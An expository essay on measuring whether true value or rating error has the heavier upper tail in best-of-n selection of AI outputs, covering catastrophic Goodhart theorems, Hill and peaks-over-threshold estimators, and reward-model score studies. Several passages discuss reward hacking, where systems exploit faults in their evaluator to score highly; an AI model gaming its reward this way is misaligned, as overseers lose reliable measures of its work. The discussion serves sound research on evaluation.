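# Estimating how heavy-tailed the quality of AI outputs is when true value cannot be observed

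## True value, rating error and the upper tail of scores

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better outputs from an AI model without retraining it. The user draws n outputs, an evaluator scores each one, and the user keeps the output with the highest score. The evaluator may be a person, a second AI model acting as a judge, or a reward model, which developers train on human judgments to give outputs a numerical score. Drawing many outputs helps a lot if a few are far more valuable than the rest. But if the evaluator occasionally overrates an output by a wide margin, drawing many outputs mostly leads the user to select those mistakes. Statisticians describe both possibilities by the upper tail of a distribution, the part above a high threshold. Only the scores can be observed, however, and they mix value with error.

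Suppose an evaluator asks a model for 1,000 research proposals, rates them all and keeps the top-rated. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 forum post, considers nearly the same case, with AI-written plans for alignment research (research on making AI systems do what their makers intend). The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Real pipelines already select on this scale. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system Chenglei Si and co-workers built for a study of research ideas generated 4,000 seed ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss-style tournament.

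Let V be the true value of a proposal, in a stated unit such as hours of research time saved. Let U be its score, converted to the same unit. The rating error X is the difference between them, so that

U = V + X.

Written this way, the equation holds by definition and requires no assumptions. The assumptions that matter are about how widely X spreads, how its upper tail behaves, and whether it is independent of V.

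V usually goes unobserved because measuring it takes too much work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea in natural language processing to carry through to code and a short paper. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Each idea took 103 hours on average. At that rate, testing all 1,000 proposals would take 103,000 expert hours, or about fifty working years. Ratings of the ideas before execution were a poor substitute. On a scale of 1 to 10, the mean effectiveness score of the AI ideas fell from 6.0 before execution to 4.1 after it, while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. Scores before and after execution were weakly correlated in most cases. The later scores are better informed, but they are still reviewers' opinions and not V itself.

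### Three classes of upper tail

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its upper tail falls more slowly than every exponential function. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, state the condition as

lim sup P(V > t) / e^(−μt) = ∞ as t → ∞, for every μ > 0.

Health-care costs are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed quantity, since they can differ by an order of magnitude between patients. Human heights are not heavy-tailed. Most American men are within 10 inches of the average of 5 feet 9.

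Subexponential distributions form a slightly narrower class. If V₁ and V₂ are two independent draws from the same distribution, the requirement is

P(V₁ + V₂ > t) / P(V₁ > t) → 2 as t → ∞.

(For distributions on the whole real line, the definition also requires that P(V > t + a) / P(V > t) → 1 for every constant a, so that a fixed shift of the threshold makes no difference in the limit. Distributions with this property are called long-tailed.) The 2 means that the total of two draws is large essentially only when one of them is large by itself, because the chance that the larger draw exceeds t is also about 2P(V > t). Insurance claims for fires and storms are the standard example, since one disaster can exceed all the year's other claims combined. The lognormal distribution is also subexponential.

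Narrower again are the power-law tails, for which

P(V > t) = t^(−α) · l(t),

where l is a slowly varying function, meaning that l(ct) / l(t) → 1 for every positive c. The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. The mean is infinite when α is below 1 and the variance when α is below 2. Wealth is the familiar case. Vilfredo Pareto found over a century ago that the richest 20 percent of Italians controlled 80 percent of the property, and an exact power law with that split has an α of about 1.16.

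Strictly speaking, the distribution of a language model's output scores cannot be heavy-tailed, because a model with a limited context length can produce only finitely many texts. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) therefore treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. The same convention makes sense for true value.

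### How the best of n grows

A convenient yardstick for the best of n draws is the level that one draw in n exceeds on average. For a power law with P(V > t) = t^(−α) above a minimum of 1, setting n · t^(−α) equal to 1 gives n^(1/α). For a standard normal distribution the leading term is √(2 ln n), which overshoots at realistic n. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, use the standard corrected form,

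√(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n)),

and simulations in *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) show a close fit to the matching limit distribution from n = 32 upwards.

| n | Normal, √(2 ln n) | Normal, corrected | Power law, α = 3 | Power law, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 22 | 100 |

The normal columns are in standard deviations above the mean, and the power-law columns are in multiples of the minimum value. Generating 10,000 outputs instead of 100 costs a hundred times as much. This raises the typical maximum by about 1.4 standard deviations under the normal distribution. Under a power law with α = 2, it multiplies the typical maximum by ten, though individual maxima vary widely around that level.

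These would be the gains if the evaluator could select on V directly. But it selects on U, and the same arithmetic applies to X, so an evaluator with power-law errors will encounter enormous errors at large n. Its average accuracy is a poor guide here because hard selection draws from a small fraction of the outputs. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *Whether or Where?* that at n = 64, the selected output already has about a 50% chance of scoring above the 99th percentile.

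### Why an extreme score usually has one extreme part

When a score is extremely high, the true value V may be large, the rating error X may be large, or both may be moderately large. The tails of the distributions of V and X determine which explanation is most likely.

Suppose V and X are independent standard normals that add up to 8. The joint density is proportional to e^(−16) at V = 4, X = 4 and to e^(−32) at V = 8, X = 0, so the even split is about nine million times as probable. Normal tails fall so fast that one value of 8 and one of 0 are much less likely than two values of 4. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that fewer than 1 percent of normal draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5.

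With power laws, by contrast, a very high total is more likely to come from one very large part than from two moderately large ones. Suppose both parts have α = 2 and a minimum of 1, and consider totals above 200. The chance that both parts exceed 100 is 1 in 100 million. The chance that at least one exceeds 200 is about 1 in 20,000, which is 5,000 times as large. The exponential distribution is the dividing case, in which every split of a given total between two positive parts is equally likely.

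Probabilists know this as the principle of a single big jump. According to *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015), they do not agree on its exact definition, and in one sense it can hold outside the heavy-tailed class as well. The form that matters for scores is an approximation for the tail of a sum:

P(U > t) ≈ P(V > t) + P(X > t),

where the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as t grows. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2008), in *Convolutions of long-tailed and subexponential distributions*, supply the conditions. V and X must be independent, and at least one of them must be subexponential. The other must have either a tail that becomes negligible by comparison, or a long tail that stays within a constant multiple of the subexponential one. Two independent power laws always qualify. Two arbitrary subexponential distributions may not, and in that case the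 approximation holds exactly when a mixture of the two is itself subexponential.

For two power laws with α = 2 and a minimum of 1, the approximation gives P(U > 20) = 0.0050, while integration gives 0.0062. At t = 100 the approximation is about 4 percent too low. It is therefore accurate far into the tail, but less accurate at the thresholds that a few hundred outputs can reach.

The approximation also gives the share of very high scores that reflect real value, which is P(V > t) / [P(V > t) + P(X > t)]. If V has α = 4 and X has α = 2, about 1 percent of scores above 10 come from a large V. If the two distributions are swapped, the share is about 99 percent. The distribution of U is the same in both cases because addition is symmetric, but selecting only the highest-scoring outputs is nearly worthless in the first case and is what the evaluator should do in the second.

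### What survives selection on a high score

Kwa and colleagues analyse an evaluator who accepts any output whose score passes a threshold t, and they derive the average true value of accepted outputs as t rises. Their Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed error. It assumes that

- V and X are independent;
- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential;
- t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞, for some p > 1.

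Then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

If the rating error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, outputs that pass an extreme threshold are on average no better than outputs picked at random. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. It may not appear under mild selection, because average value can rise at first as the threshold increases and then fall back.

For two power laws, the last condition requires the tail index of V to exceed that of X by more than 1, so it is not enough for the error to have the heavier tail. Indices of 4 for V and 2 for X satisfy the condition, but 3 and 2.5 do not. With the second pair, the sum approximation implies that the share of scores above t that come from a large V falls from roughly 9 percent at t = 100 to 1 percent at t = 10,000. The average true value of outputs scoring above t still rises, from about 15 to about 150, because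 the rare successes are so large. An evaluator in that position is almost always wrong about the top-rated output but still gains on average by selecting more strictly. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the evaluator can tolerate many disappointing outputs.

Theorem 6 covers light-tailed error. V and X must again be independent, V must have a finite mean and no upper bound, and the error must satisfy

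P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Then

E[V | V + X > t] → ∞ as t → ∞.

Here the average true value of accepted outputs grows without bound as selection gets harder, whatever the shape of V's tail. Normal errors meet the condition. Exponential errors do not, because each further unit of t cuts their tail by the same factor, so they fall under neither theorem. If V has the sufficiently heavier tail, V and the error can swap roles in Theorem 5. The average error of accepted outputs then returns to its ordinary level, and harder selection raises true value instead.

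V often has an upper bound, as when it records only whether an answer is correct. Gui and colleagues derive the limits for that case, again assuming independent error. As the number of outputs grows, the expected value of the selected output approaches the maximum under normal error, the unselected average under heavy-tailed error, and a level in between under Laplace error, which has exponential tails on both sides. For example, if half of all answers are correct and the Laplace error has scale 1, their formula gives a maximum accuracy of 73 percent, however many answers the user draws.

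Limiting behavior may appear only at an n well beyond what a user would pay for. In simulations with n up to 512, Gui and colleagues used Student-t errors, which are roughly normal in the middle but have power-law tails. With tail indices from 2.5 to 6, true value began to fall within that range of n in every setting they tried. With an index of 30, it was still rising at 512, though the theory places both cases in the same class. A practical estimate therefore has to measure how heavy the error tail is, because the label "heavy" doesn't determine whether the downturn comes at 50 outputs or at 50 million.

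All these results depend heavily on the assumption that rating error is independent of true value. Independence guarantees that selecting on a high score does no worse on average than picking at random. Kwa and colleagues concede that real evaluators seem to violate this assumption.

### Which tail is heavier by default

Neither theory nor common experience settles whether V or X has the heavier tail, so the question calls for measurement. People who work on the problem disagree about the answer. In the comments under *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* (2024), a forum post on the same line of research, a reader asked what happens when value and error are both heavy-tailed. Kwa answered that, realistically, error is heavier-tailed than value by default, and that the outcome depends mostly on how good the most overrated outputs are, because value and error will not be independent.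 The reader expected both tails to be extremely heavy and arguably of the same order, and asked why the error tail should be heavier.

Kwa gave two reasons. The first is that Goodhart's law is very common, and most things work only because people watch their metrics and revise the ones that stop tracking what matters. The second is that systems that exploit faults in their reward often score very high on it. Kwa allowed that a reward model might make errors smaller than the differences in value if it were as capable as the system it scores and had a steady supply of new data. The reader was more pessimistic, concluding that without independence one can predict effectively nothing.

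Neither of them offered a measurement. Kwa's reasons seem sound, but they come from cases in which a system optimises against its evaluator. An evaluator who reads 1,000 proposals from a fixed model faces a milder problem. The default could differ between these two situations, and between types of output such as research proposals and short programs.

Researchers hold four views on whether measurement can settle the question when V cannot be observed. The most optimistic is that the scores are enough, because Hill estimates and peaks-over-threshold fits can measure their upper tail, and a light tail in U makes a heavy tail in X unlikely. A second view is that the scores are informative only when combined with a model of the noise, or with repeated ratings of the same outputs that reveal the noise. A third, stricter view is that only real outcomes, such as executed projects or checked proofs,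 can distinguish a valuable output from an overrated one. Others reject the question in this form because they think value and error depend on each other in ways that no tail index captures.

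## How Hill estimates and peaks-over-threshold fits work

The Hill estimator and peaks over threshold are two standard ways to measure how heavy an upper tail is. The Hill estimator assumes a power-law tail and estimates its index from the largest observations. Peaks over threshold fits a more flexible curve, which can also describe exponential-like and bounded tails. In their basic form, both methods assume the observations are exact, as when an evaluator has carried out each proposal and knows how many hours it saved. Even with exact data, the two methods can give very different answers if there are only a few large values.

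### The Hill estimator

Suppose V has an exact power-law tail above a threshold u, so that P(V > t) is proportional to t^(−α) for every t ≥ u. For an output above the threshold, consider the log-excess ln(V/u). It exceeds y exactly when V exceeds u·e^y, so

P(ln(V/u) > y | V > u) = (u·e^y / u)^(−α) = e^(−αy).

This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The problem of estimating a tail index therefore reduces to estimating the mean of an exponential distribution, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of that mean is the sample average. If V₁ ≥ V₂ ≥ … are the observations sorted from the largest down, and k of them exceed u, the Hill estimator is

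H = (1/k) · [ln(V₁/u) + ln(V₂/u) + … + ln(V_k/u)].

H estimates 1/α, which for a power law is also the shape parameter ξ. Most users set u equal to the (k+1)th largest observation, so choosing k also sets the threshold. Hill (1975), in *A Simple General Approach to Inference About the Tail of a Distribution*, stressed that the method assumes a particular form only for the tail of the distribution.

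Exponential log-excesses have a standard deviation equal to their mean, 1/α, so the standard error of their average, H, is (1/α)/√k, which can be estimated as H/√k. *Asymptotic and finite sample properties of Hill-type estimators* (Kim and Kokoszka, 2022) gives the 95% interval for 1/α as H ± 1.96·H/√k. The relative standard error is 1/√k, which is 32 percent with 10 observations above the threshold and 10 percent with 100, however many outputs lie below it.

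Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, use an estimator equivalent to Hill's, but their α is the exponent of the density, which is the tail index plus 1. They also show why the older method of fitting a straight line to a histogram on logarithmic axes is unreliable. On 10,000 simulated values with a tail index of 1.5, maximum likelihood gave an estimate of 1.50, with a standard error of 0.02, while a least-squares line through a histogram with equal-width bins gave 0.39.

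Suppose the five largest values in a set of executed proposals are 40, 25, 18, 14 and 12 hours saved, and the threshold is 10. The ratios to the threshold are 4, 2.5, 1.8, 1.4 and 1.2, and their logarithms are 1.386, 0.916, 0.588, 0.336 and 0.182. The average of the logarithms is about 0.68, so the estimate of α, which is the reciprocal, is about 1.5. If that were right, true value would have a finite mean and an infinite variance, and drawing many outputs would be very worthwhile.

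The standard error is 0.68/√5, or about 0.30. The 95% interval for 1/α runs from 0.08 to 1.28, so the interval for α runs from about 0.8 to 12. The mean is infinite at the lower end, while at the upper end the best of 1,000 draws is typically less than twice the minimum.

With k = 5, the normal approximation behind that interval is poor. The sum of five exponential log-excesses has a gamma distribution, and an interval based on it runs from about 0.5 to 3.0. This excludes very light tails, but the mean and the variance could each still be finite or infinite. The interval also assumes that the tail above 10 hours is a power law, which five values can't establish.

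### The estimate depends on where zero is

Adding 10 hours to every value and to the threshold gives values of 50, 35, 28, 24 and 22 and a threshold of 20. The differences between outputs stay the same, but the ratio of each value to the threshold shrinks, so the Hill estimate falls to about 0.42 and α rises to about 2.4. Adding 90 hours instead gives an α of about 9. Subtracting 5 hours instead gives an α just below 1, for which the mean is infinite.

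Multiplying every value by a constant, as in converting hours to minutes, leaves the ratios and the estimate unchanged. So the Hill estimator makes sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as hours saved or money. Ratings have no natural zero, so an evaluator could relabel a scale of 1 to 10 as 0 to 9 without changing the meaning of any rating, but the Hill estimate would change.

In theory, where the scale's zero is set stops mattering at large enough values. If P(V > t) is proportional to (t − s)^(−α) for some shift s, the effective exponent at level t is α·t/(t − s), which tends to α as t grows. With a shift of 10, the effective exponent is twice α at t = 20 and still 11 percent above α at t = 100.

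A large sample may not solve the problem. Aban and Meerschaert (2001), in *Shifted Hill's Estimator for Heavy Tails*, tested the Hill estimator on stable distributions, the family of possible limits for sums of many independent draws. They generated 1,000 samples of 20,000 values with a true α of 1.8, or a 1/α of 0.556. Using the top 500 values of each sample, the ordinary Hill estimates of 1/α averaged 0.375 with a standard deviation of 0.019. An analyst would have concluded with confidence that α was about 2.7 and the variance finite, when it was infinite. Although the samples were already centred on zero, the best-fitting shift was about 1.5. It varied with the number of top values used because it described the shape of the curve near the threshold, not a natural zero.

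To correct this, Aban and Meerschaert estimate the shift along with α. In the same simulation, this raised the average estimate to 0.592, much closer to the true value, but also raised the standard deviation to 0.068. The original estimator did better for smaller α. The choice of estimator has mattered in finance. Analysts of price changes had typically found an α of around 3 from the top 50 of 3,000 observations, and a critic replied that Hill's estimator inflates α for such data.

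### Peaks over threshold

Peaks over threshold uses the excess V − u itself instead of its logarithm. It relies on a theorem that statisticians name after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. For a large class of distributions, the excess over u comes to follow a single family of curves as u rises towards the top of the range. This is the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(V − u > y | V > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ),

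with e^(−y/β) taking its place when ξ = 0. The scale β is positive and may change with the threshold. The shape ξ stays the same. The theorem covers most distributions that anyone would use as a model: Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, described the condition for his method as one that all common continuous distributions satisfy.

Simple cases show where the formula comes from. For an exact power law, the probability that V exceeds u + y, given that it exceeds u, is (1 + y/u)^(−α). This is the generalized Pareto formula with ξ = 1/α and β = u/α. An exponential variable has the same excess distribution over every threshold, so ξ = 0. If V is uniform between 0 and 1, its excess over u is uniform between 0 and 1 − u, so ξ = −1.

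A positive ξ therefore means a power-law tail with index 1/ξ. A negative ξ means that V has an upper limit, which the fit estimates as u + β/|ξ|. *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (Ghosh and Resnick, 2009) points out that the case ξ = 0 includes distributions as different as the normal and the log-normal. Of these two, only the log-normal is heavy-tailed, so establishing that ξ is zero doesn't show whether the tail is heavy in the sense that matters for selection.

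To fit the curve by maximum likelihood, the analyst picks a threshold, computes the k excesses y₁, …, y_k, and searches numerically for the ξ and β that maximise

−k·ln β − (1 + 1/ξ) · [ln(1 + ξy₁/β) + … + ln(1 + ξy_k/β)].

This expression uses only the excesses. Adding 10 to every value and to the threshold leaves each excess unchanged, so the fitted shape and scale stay the same. The fit therefore doesn't depend on where zero is arbitrarily set, but a rating scale with a maximum score still causes difficulties.

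The Hill estimator is the special case in which the analyst sets β equal to ξu, as an exact power law requires. The estimate therefore depends on where zero is set, because u is a distance from zero. The estimate is also always positive, even for data with no tail index. In a very large sample from a standard normal distribution, the top 5 percent of values give a Hill estimate of about 0.21, or an α of about 4.7, while the top 0.1 percent give an α of about 12. As Clauset and colleagues warn, the maximum-likelihood estimate is only the best power law for the data, and analysts need a separate test to establish whether a power law fits at all.

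The extra flexibility makes the peaks-over-threshold estimate less precise. In large samples, the standard error of the fitted ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k, compared with ξ/√k for Hill. When ξ is 0.5, the peaks-over-threshold standard error is three times as large, so the method needs nine times as many observations for the same precision.

The five values exceed the threshold of 10 by 30, 15, 8, 4 and 2, and the likelihood peaks at a shape of about −0.5. This peak is only local, because the likelihood has no upper limit for shapes below −1. Taken literally, the fit means that no proposal can save more than about 48 hours, whereas the Hill estimate from the same values implied a power law with infinite variance. But the log-likelihood of the bounded fit is only 0.8 higher than that of the power law, and rejecting the power law at the usual 5 percent level would take a difference of about 1.9. Both models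 fit the five values acceptably, so reporting only one would mostly reflect the analyst's assumption about the tail.

### Choosing the threshold

Both methods require a threshold, and theory gives only general guidance on where to set it. The Hill estimator converges to 1/α if k grows without limit while k/n, the fraction of observations used, shrinks to zero. In any actual sample, a small k gives a noisy estimate, while a large k includes observations below the region where the power law holds.

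To calculate the size of each error for a particular distribution, suppose that P(V > t) = (1 + t)^(−2) for t ≥ 0. This is a power law with α = 2 whose smallest value is 0 instead of 1, so the true 1/α is 0.5. With 1,000 outputs and a threshold that k of them exceed on average, the Hill estimator behaves as follows.

| k | Average estimate of 1/α | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
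| 50 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

The combined error is smallest when k is near 40. At k = 200, the typical 95% interval for α runs from about 1.2 to 1.6, a narrow range that excludes the true value of 2. The standard error formula doesn't include bias, so the standard error keeps shrinking as k grows, even after the combined error starts to rise.

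*How to Make a Hill Plot* (Drees, de Haan and Resnick, 2000) derives the general version of this trade-off. It approximates the Hill estimate as the sum of 1/α, a random error of order (1/α)/√k, and a bias that depends on how quickly the tail approaches a power law. The best k makes the random error and the bias about equal in size. But the bias depends on features of the distribution that the analyst doesn't know, and the automatic methods for choosing k have their own tuning constants, which affect the result in finite samples.

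Drees and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the estimate. A Hill plot shows it for every k, and the analyst looks for a range of k over which it is roughly flat. This works well when the data are close to an exact power law, and also for a well-known set of Danish fire-insurance claims. Other cases are much less clear. They write of a Hill plot for 5,000 draws from a stable distribution with α = 0.2 that "One would have to be paranormal to discern with confidence the true value". Plotting k on a logarithmic scale spreads out the small values of k and often reveals a flat stretch that the ordinary plot compresses. The ordinary plot is better for exact power laws, so they advise making both.

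Mean-excess plots serve the same purpose for peaks over threshold. The mean excess is the average amount by which observations above u exceed it. For a generalized Pareto distribution starting at zero, with ξ below 1, it is

E[V − u | V > u] = (β + ξu) / (1 − ξ),

which is a straight line in u with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The line rises for a power law, stays level for an exponential tail and falls for a bounded one. It is straight because, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) explains, raising the threshold from u to v leaves the excesses generalized Pareto with the same ξ, while the scale grows linearly with v. The analyst looks for the point above which the plot becomes straight and puts the threshold there. Ghosh and Resnick (2010), in *When does the mean excess plot look linear?*, examined the reverse inference and showed, under some extra assumptions, that only this family produces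 a straight plot.

The right-hand end of such a plot is based on very few observations. In *Micro-level Reserving for General Insurance Claims using a Long Short-Term Memory Network* (2022), the plot for insurance payments is roughly straight between 32,000 and 60,000, then drops sharply where too few payments remain for a reliable average. The chosen threshold is 32,000, close to the 99.5th percentile. A second plot, of the fitted shape and scale against the threshold, supports this choice, because 32,000 is about the lowest threshold above which both estimates stay nearly constant.

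For the five proposals, the mean excess is 11.8 hours at a threshold of 10, 12.3 at 12, 13.7 at 14, 14.5 at 18 and 15 at 25. The last figure comes from a single proposal. A least-squares line through these points has a slope of 0.22, which implies a ξ of about 0.18, between the Hill estimate of 0.68 and the maximum-likelihood fit of −0.5. Fitting a line this way is common, but Ghosh and Resnick caution that nobody had proved that the slope converges to the right value, even where the plot converges to a line. When ξ is 1 or more, the mean is infinite or borderline infinite, and the plot does not converge to any fixed line.

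Quantile plots compare the sorted data with the values expected under a fitted distribution. For a power law, the analyst plots the log-excess of the ith largest observation against −ln(i/k). The points should lie near a line through the origin with slope ξ. If they bend downwards at the right, the largest values are smaller than a power law would produce. Quantile plots suit very heavy tails better than mean-excess plots because they do not require a finite mean.

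The standard error also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. AI outputs may not meet this condition, because evaluators pool outputs from different prompts and some systems revise earlier outputs to make new ones. *Tail Index Estimation for Dependent Data* (Resnick and Stărică, 1998) proves that the Hill estimator still converges for several kinds of dependent series. *Extreme value inference for heterogeneous heavy-tailed data* (Daouia, Hachem and Stupfler, 2026) covers independent observations from different populations, where the estimate describes the tail of the average distribution. If one prompt in twenty produces heavy-tailed value and the others don't, the pooled estimate will reflect that prompt once the threshold is high enough, and will give little information about the other nineteen.

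### Log-normal or power law

The log-normal distribution is the most troublesome alternative to a power law because the two can look almost the same over the range that a sample covers. A variable is log-normal if its logarithm is normally distributed, which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. The log-normal's tail eventually falls faster than any power law, so its ξ is 0.

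Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009), in *Gibrat's law for cities*, explain why. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln V, the log-normal density is proportional to t^(−1−α(t)), where

α(t) = (ln t − 2μ) / (2σ²).

This has the form of a power law, except that the exponent rises slowly with t. When t grows by a factor λ, the exponent rises by ln λ / (2σ²). With σ = 3.4 it rises by only 0.3 while t grows a thousandfold. With σ = 1.25 it rises by about 1.5 while t grows a hundredfold, which a good test should detect. (The slope of the density on logarithmic axes changes twice as fast as this exponent, but it too is nearly constant when σ is large.)

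Hill plots don't necessarily distinguish a log-normal distribution from a power law. At the four values of k in the table above, a log-normal with σ = 1.4 would give average Hill estimates of 0.47, 0.59, 0.66 and 0.78, while the power law gave 0.54, 0.59, 0.64 and 0.73. The differences are well within one standard error for k up to 100 and about one standard error at k = 200. With a million outputs and k = 1,000, the averages would be 0.39 for the log-normal and 0.51 for the power law, with standard errors below 0.02. An analyst could easily tell them apart at that sample size, but few evaluators will ever have a million outputs of known value.

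The difference matters most to an evaluator who wants to predict the benefit of drawing more outputs. The level that one output in a million exceeds is about 33 times the level that one in a thousand exceeds under this power law, but only about 10 times under the log-normal distribution. A sample of 1,000 outputs provides almost no evidence about which prediction is right.

A long dispute over the sizes of American cities shows how hard it is to tell a power-law tail from a log-normal one, and how a better test can help. Using the 2000 census, Jan Eeckhout found that a log-normal distribution described cities of all sizes. Moshe Levy replied that the largest 0.6 percent of cities, which hold over 23 percent of the population, follow a power law. Eeckhout answered that the top of the distribution lay within the confidence bands of his log-normal fit, and that a researcher interested in the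 tail could use either distribution. Malevergne and colleagues attributed the disagreement to tests that were too weak because they compared the hypothesis with every possible alternative at once.

Their own test compares a power law above a threshold with a log-normal distribution above the same threshold. Taking logarithms turns these into an exponential distribution and a truncated normal one. The test uses the ratio of the standard deviation of the log-excesses to their mean, which is 1 for an exponential distribution and lower for a truncated normal one. No unbiased test of these two hypotheses has more power. For roughly the 1,000 largest cities, the test favoured a power law with α of about 1.4. When they included smaller cities, the log-normal distribution fitted better. The Hill plot was consistent with this, with a plateau near 0.7 for the largest cities, whereas ten simulated log-normal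 samples showed no plateau.

So the question can be answered with enough exact data. Clauset and colleagues propose a procedure with three steps. The analyst first estimates the threshold and exponent, then tests whether a power law fits at all, rejecting it if the p-value is 0.1 or less, and finally compares the power law with alternative distributions by their likelihoods. *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) gives the usual form of this comparison. The analyst sums the differences in log-density between the two fitted distributions over the k observations in the tail, then divides the sum by √k times the standard deviation of those differences. A result near zero means that neither distribution fits clearly better.

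*Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) notes that a likelihood ratio shows which of two distributions fits better, but both may fit badly. The better fit can also switch back and forth as the threshold changes. *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) finds that rounding makes distributions harder to tell apart, and that a log-normal distribution can look like a power law over a wide range of sample sizes. Whole-number ratings are rounded data, so an evaluator who sees only ratings has a harder problem than a demographer counting the inhabitants of cities, even before accounting for rating error.

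## The view that the scores alone can reveal the answer

Scoring takes little time or compute, so evaluators can collect almost as many scores as they want. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts and plotted the results in about 5 hours on a single GPU. Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, nearly 29 million in all. With samples that large, an analyst can set a high threshold and still have hundreds of observations above it, whereas the executed proposals supplied only five.

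Some simple mathematics also supports the view. Suppose V and X are independent, and at least half of all outputs receive an error of zero or more. Any output with V above t and a non-negative error has a score above t, so

P(U > t) ≥ P(V > t) · P(X ≥ 0) ≥ ½ · P(V > t).

If one output in 10,000 scores above 10 hours, then at most two in 10,000 can really be worth more than 10 hours. A matching limit applies to errors. If m is the median true value, P(X > t) is at most 2 · P(U > m + t). Under independence, a light-tailed score therefore rules out a heavy upper tail in either part. (If most errors are negative, the same argument works after a constant shift.)

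A heavy-tailed score is less informative than a light-tailed one. The score V + X can exceed t only if V or X exceeds t/2, so at least one of them must have a heavy upper tail, whether or not they are independent. If V and X are independent power laws, the score's tail index is the smaller of their two indices. An estimate of α = 2 for the scores then means that one part has an index of 2 and the other an index of 2 or more, but it doesn't show which is which. The case for relying on scores is therefore strongest when they are light-tailed.

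### Light-tailed scores in two reward models

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two openly available reward models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark for such models. One was an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B, with about 1.4 billion parameters, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha, with about 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Starling also scored 16,000 texts of at most 133 tokens, which the chat model Llama 7B-chat had generated from five random tokens.

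The Pythia-based model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts were both approximately normal, though Starling's were slightly skewed to the left. A Hill plot should stabilize if the tail follows a power law, but the plot for Starling's scores never did. A quantile plot of the same scores against the exponential distribution bent downwards, which indicates a tail lighter than exponential.

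Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They were skewed to the right and had a heavier tail than a normal distribution. The quantile plot contained an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 at the higher values but fluctuated at the lower ones. For a power law, 0.20 would mean an α of 5. But the top 5 percent of a normal sample gives almost the same estimate, and a reward model's scale has no natural zero, so the Hill plots are weak evidence here either way. The quantile plots are better evidence because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their shape. Kwa and colleagues gave the ambiguous case less weight because they considered text from a chat model a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

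Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring texts directly, using an algorithm that repeatedly replaces tokens to raise the score. After 1,000 iterations, the best text scored 2.24, while Llama's ordinary output averaged 0.33. Llama would produce that text with a probability of about e^(−1340). The search found no enormous scores, but it covered only a tiny part of a space of more than 10^2000 sequences.

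Kwa and colleagues infer from these results that the error is probably light-tailed too. They call a light-tailed score a strong indication of light-tailed error, but not proof, because V and X could both be heavy-tailed while their sum is light-tailed. They consider this unusual and do not expect it in practice.

By the inequality above, the exception requires V and X to be dependent, since independent parts cannot cancel this way. Such dependence may be more common than they suggest. Suppose the true value of outputs ranges from disastrous to brilliant, with heavy tails in both directions, and a rater gives every output between 4 and 7 points. The error is then hugely positive for the disastrous outputs and hugely negative for the brilliant ones. Any rating scale with a maximum produces light-tailed scores, whatever it measures.

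A reward model's scale usually has no maximum, but it also has no fixed unit. Developers typically train reward models to predict which of two outputs people prefer, and this objective doesn't make a one-point difference worth a constant number of hours. If hours saved follow a power law with α = 2 and the reward model's score is their logarithm, the scores have an exponential tail. Best-of-n selection picks the same output whether it uses the scores or the hours, because it depends only on the ranking. Light-tailed scores are therefore evidence about value on the reward model's own scale, and hours saved could still be heavy-tailed.

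The conversion also works in reverse. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) create heavy-tailed rewards for some experiments with a power transformation that preserves the ranking, and for others by adding heavy-tailed noise. They cite Kwa and colleagues for heavy tails in reward-model scores, although the measurements in that paper mostly pointed to light tails.

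Sample size also limits the result. If Llama wrote a text that exploits a fault in Starling once in 50,000 attempts, there would be about a 73 percent chance that none of the 16,000 samples was such a text. That hardly matters to an evaluator who picks the best of 1,000 outputs, since 16,000 samples include about 16 outputs as rare as one in 1,000. It matters more to a developer who trains a model against Starling's scores, because training can make a very rare kind of output common.

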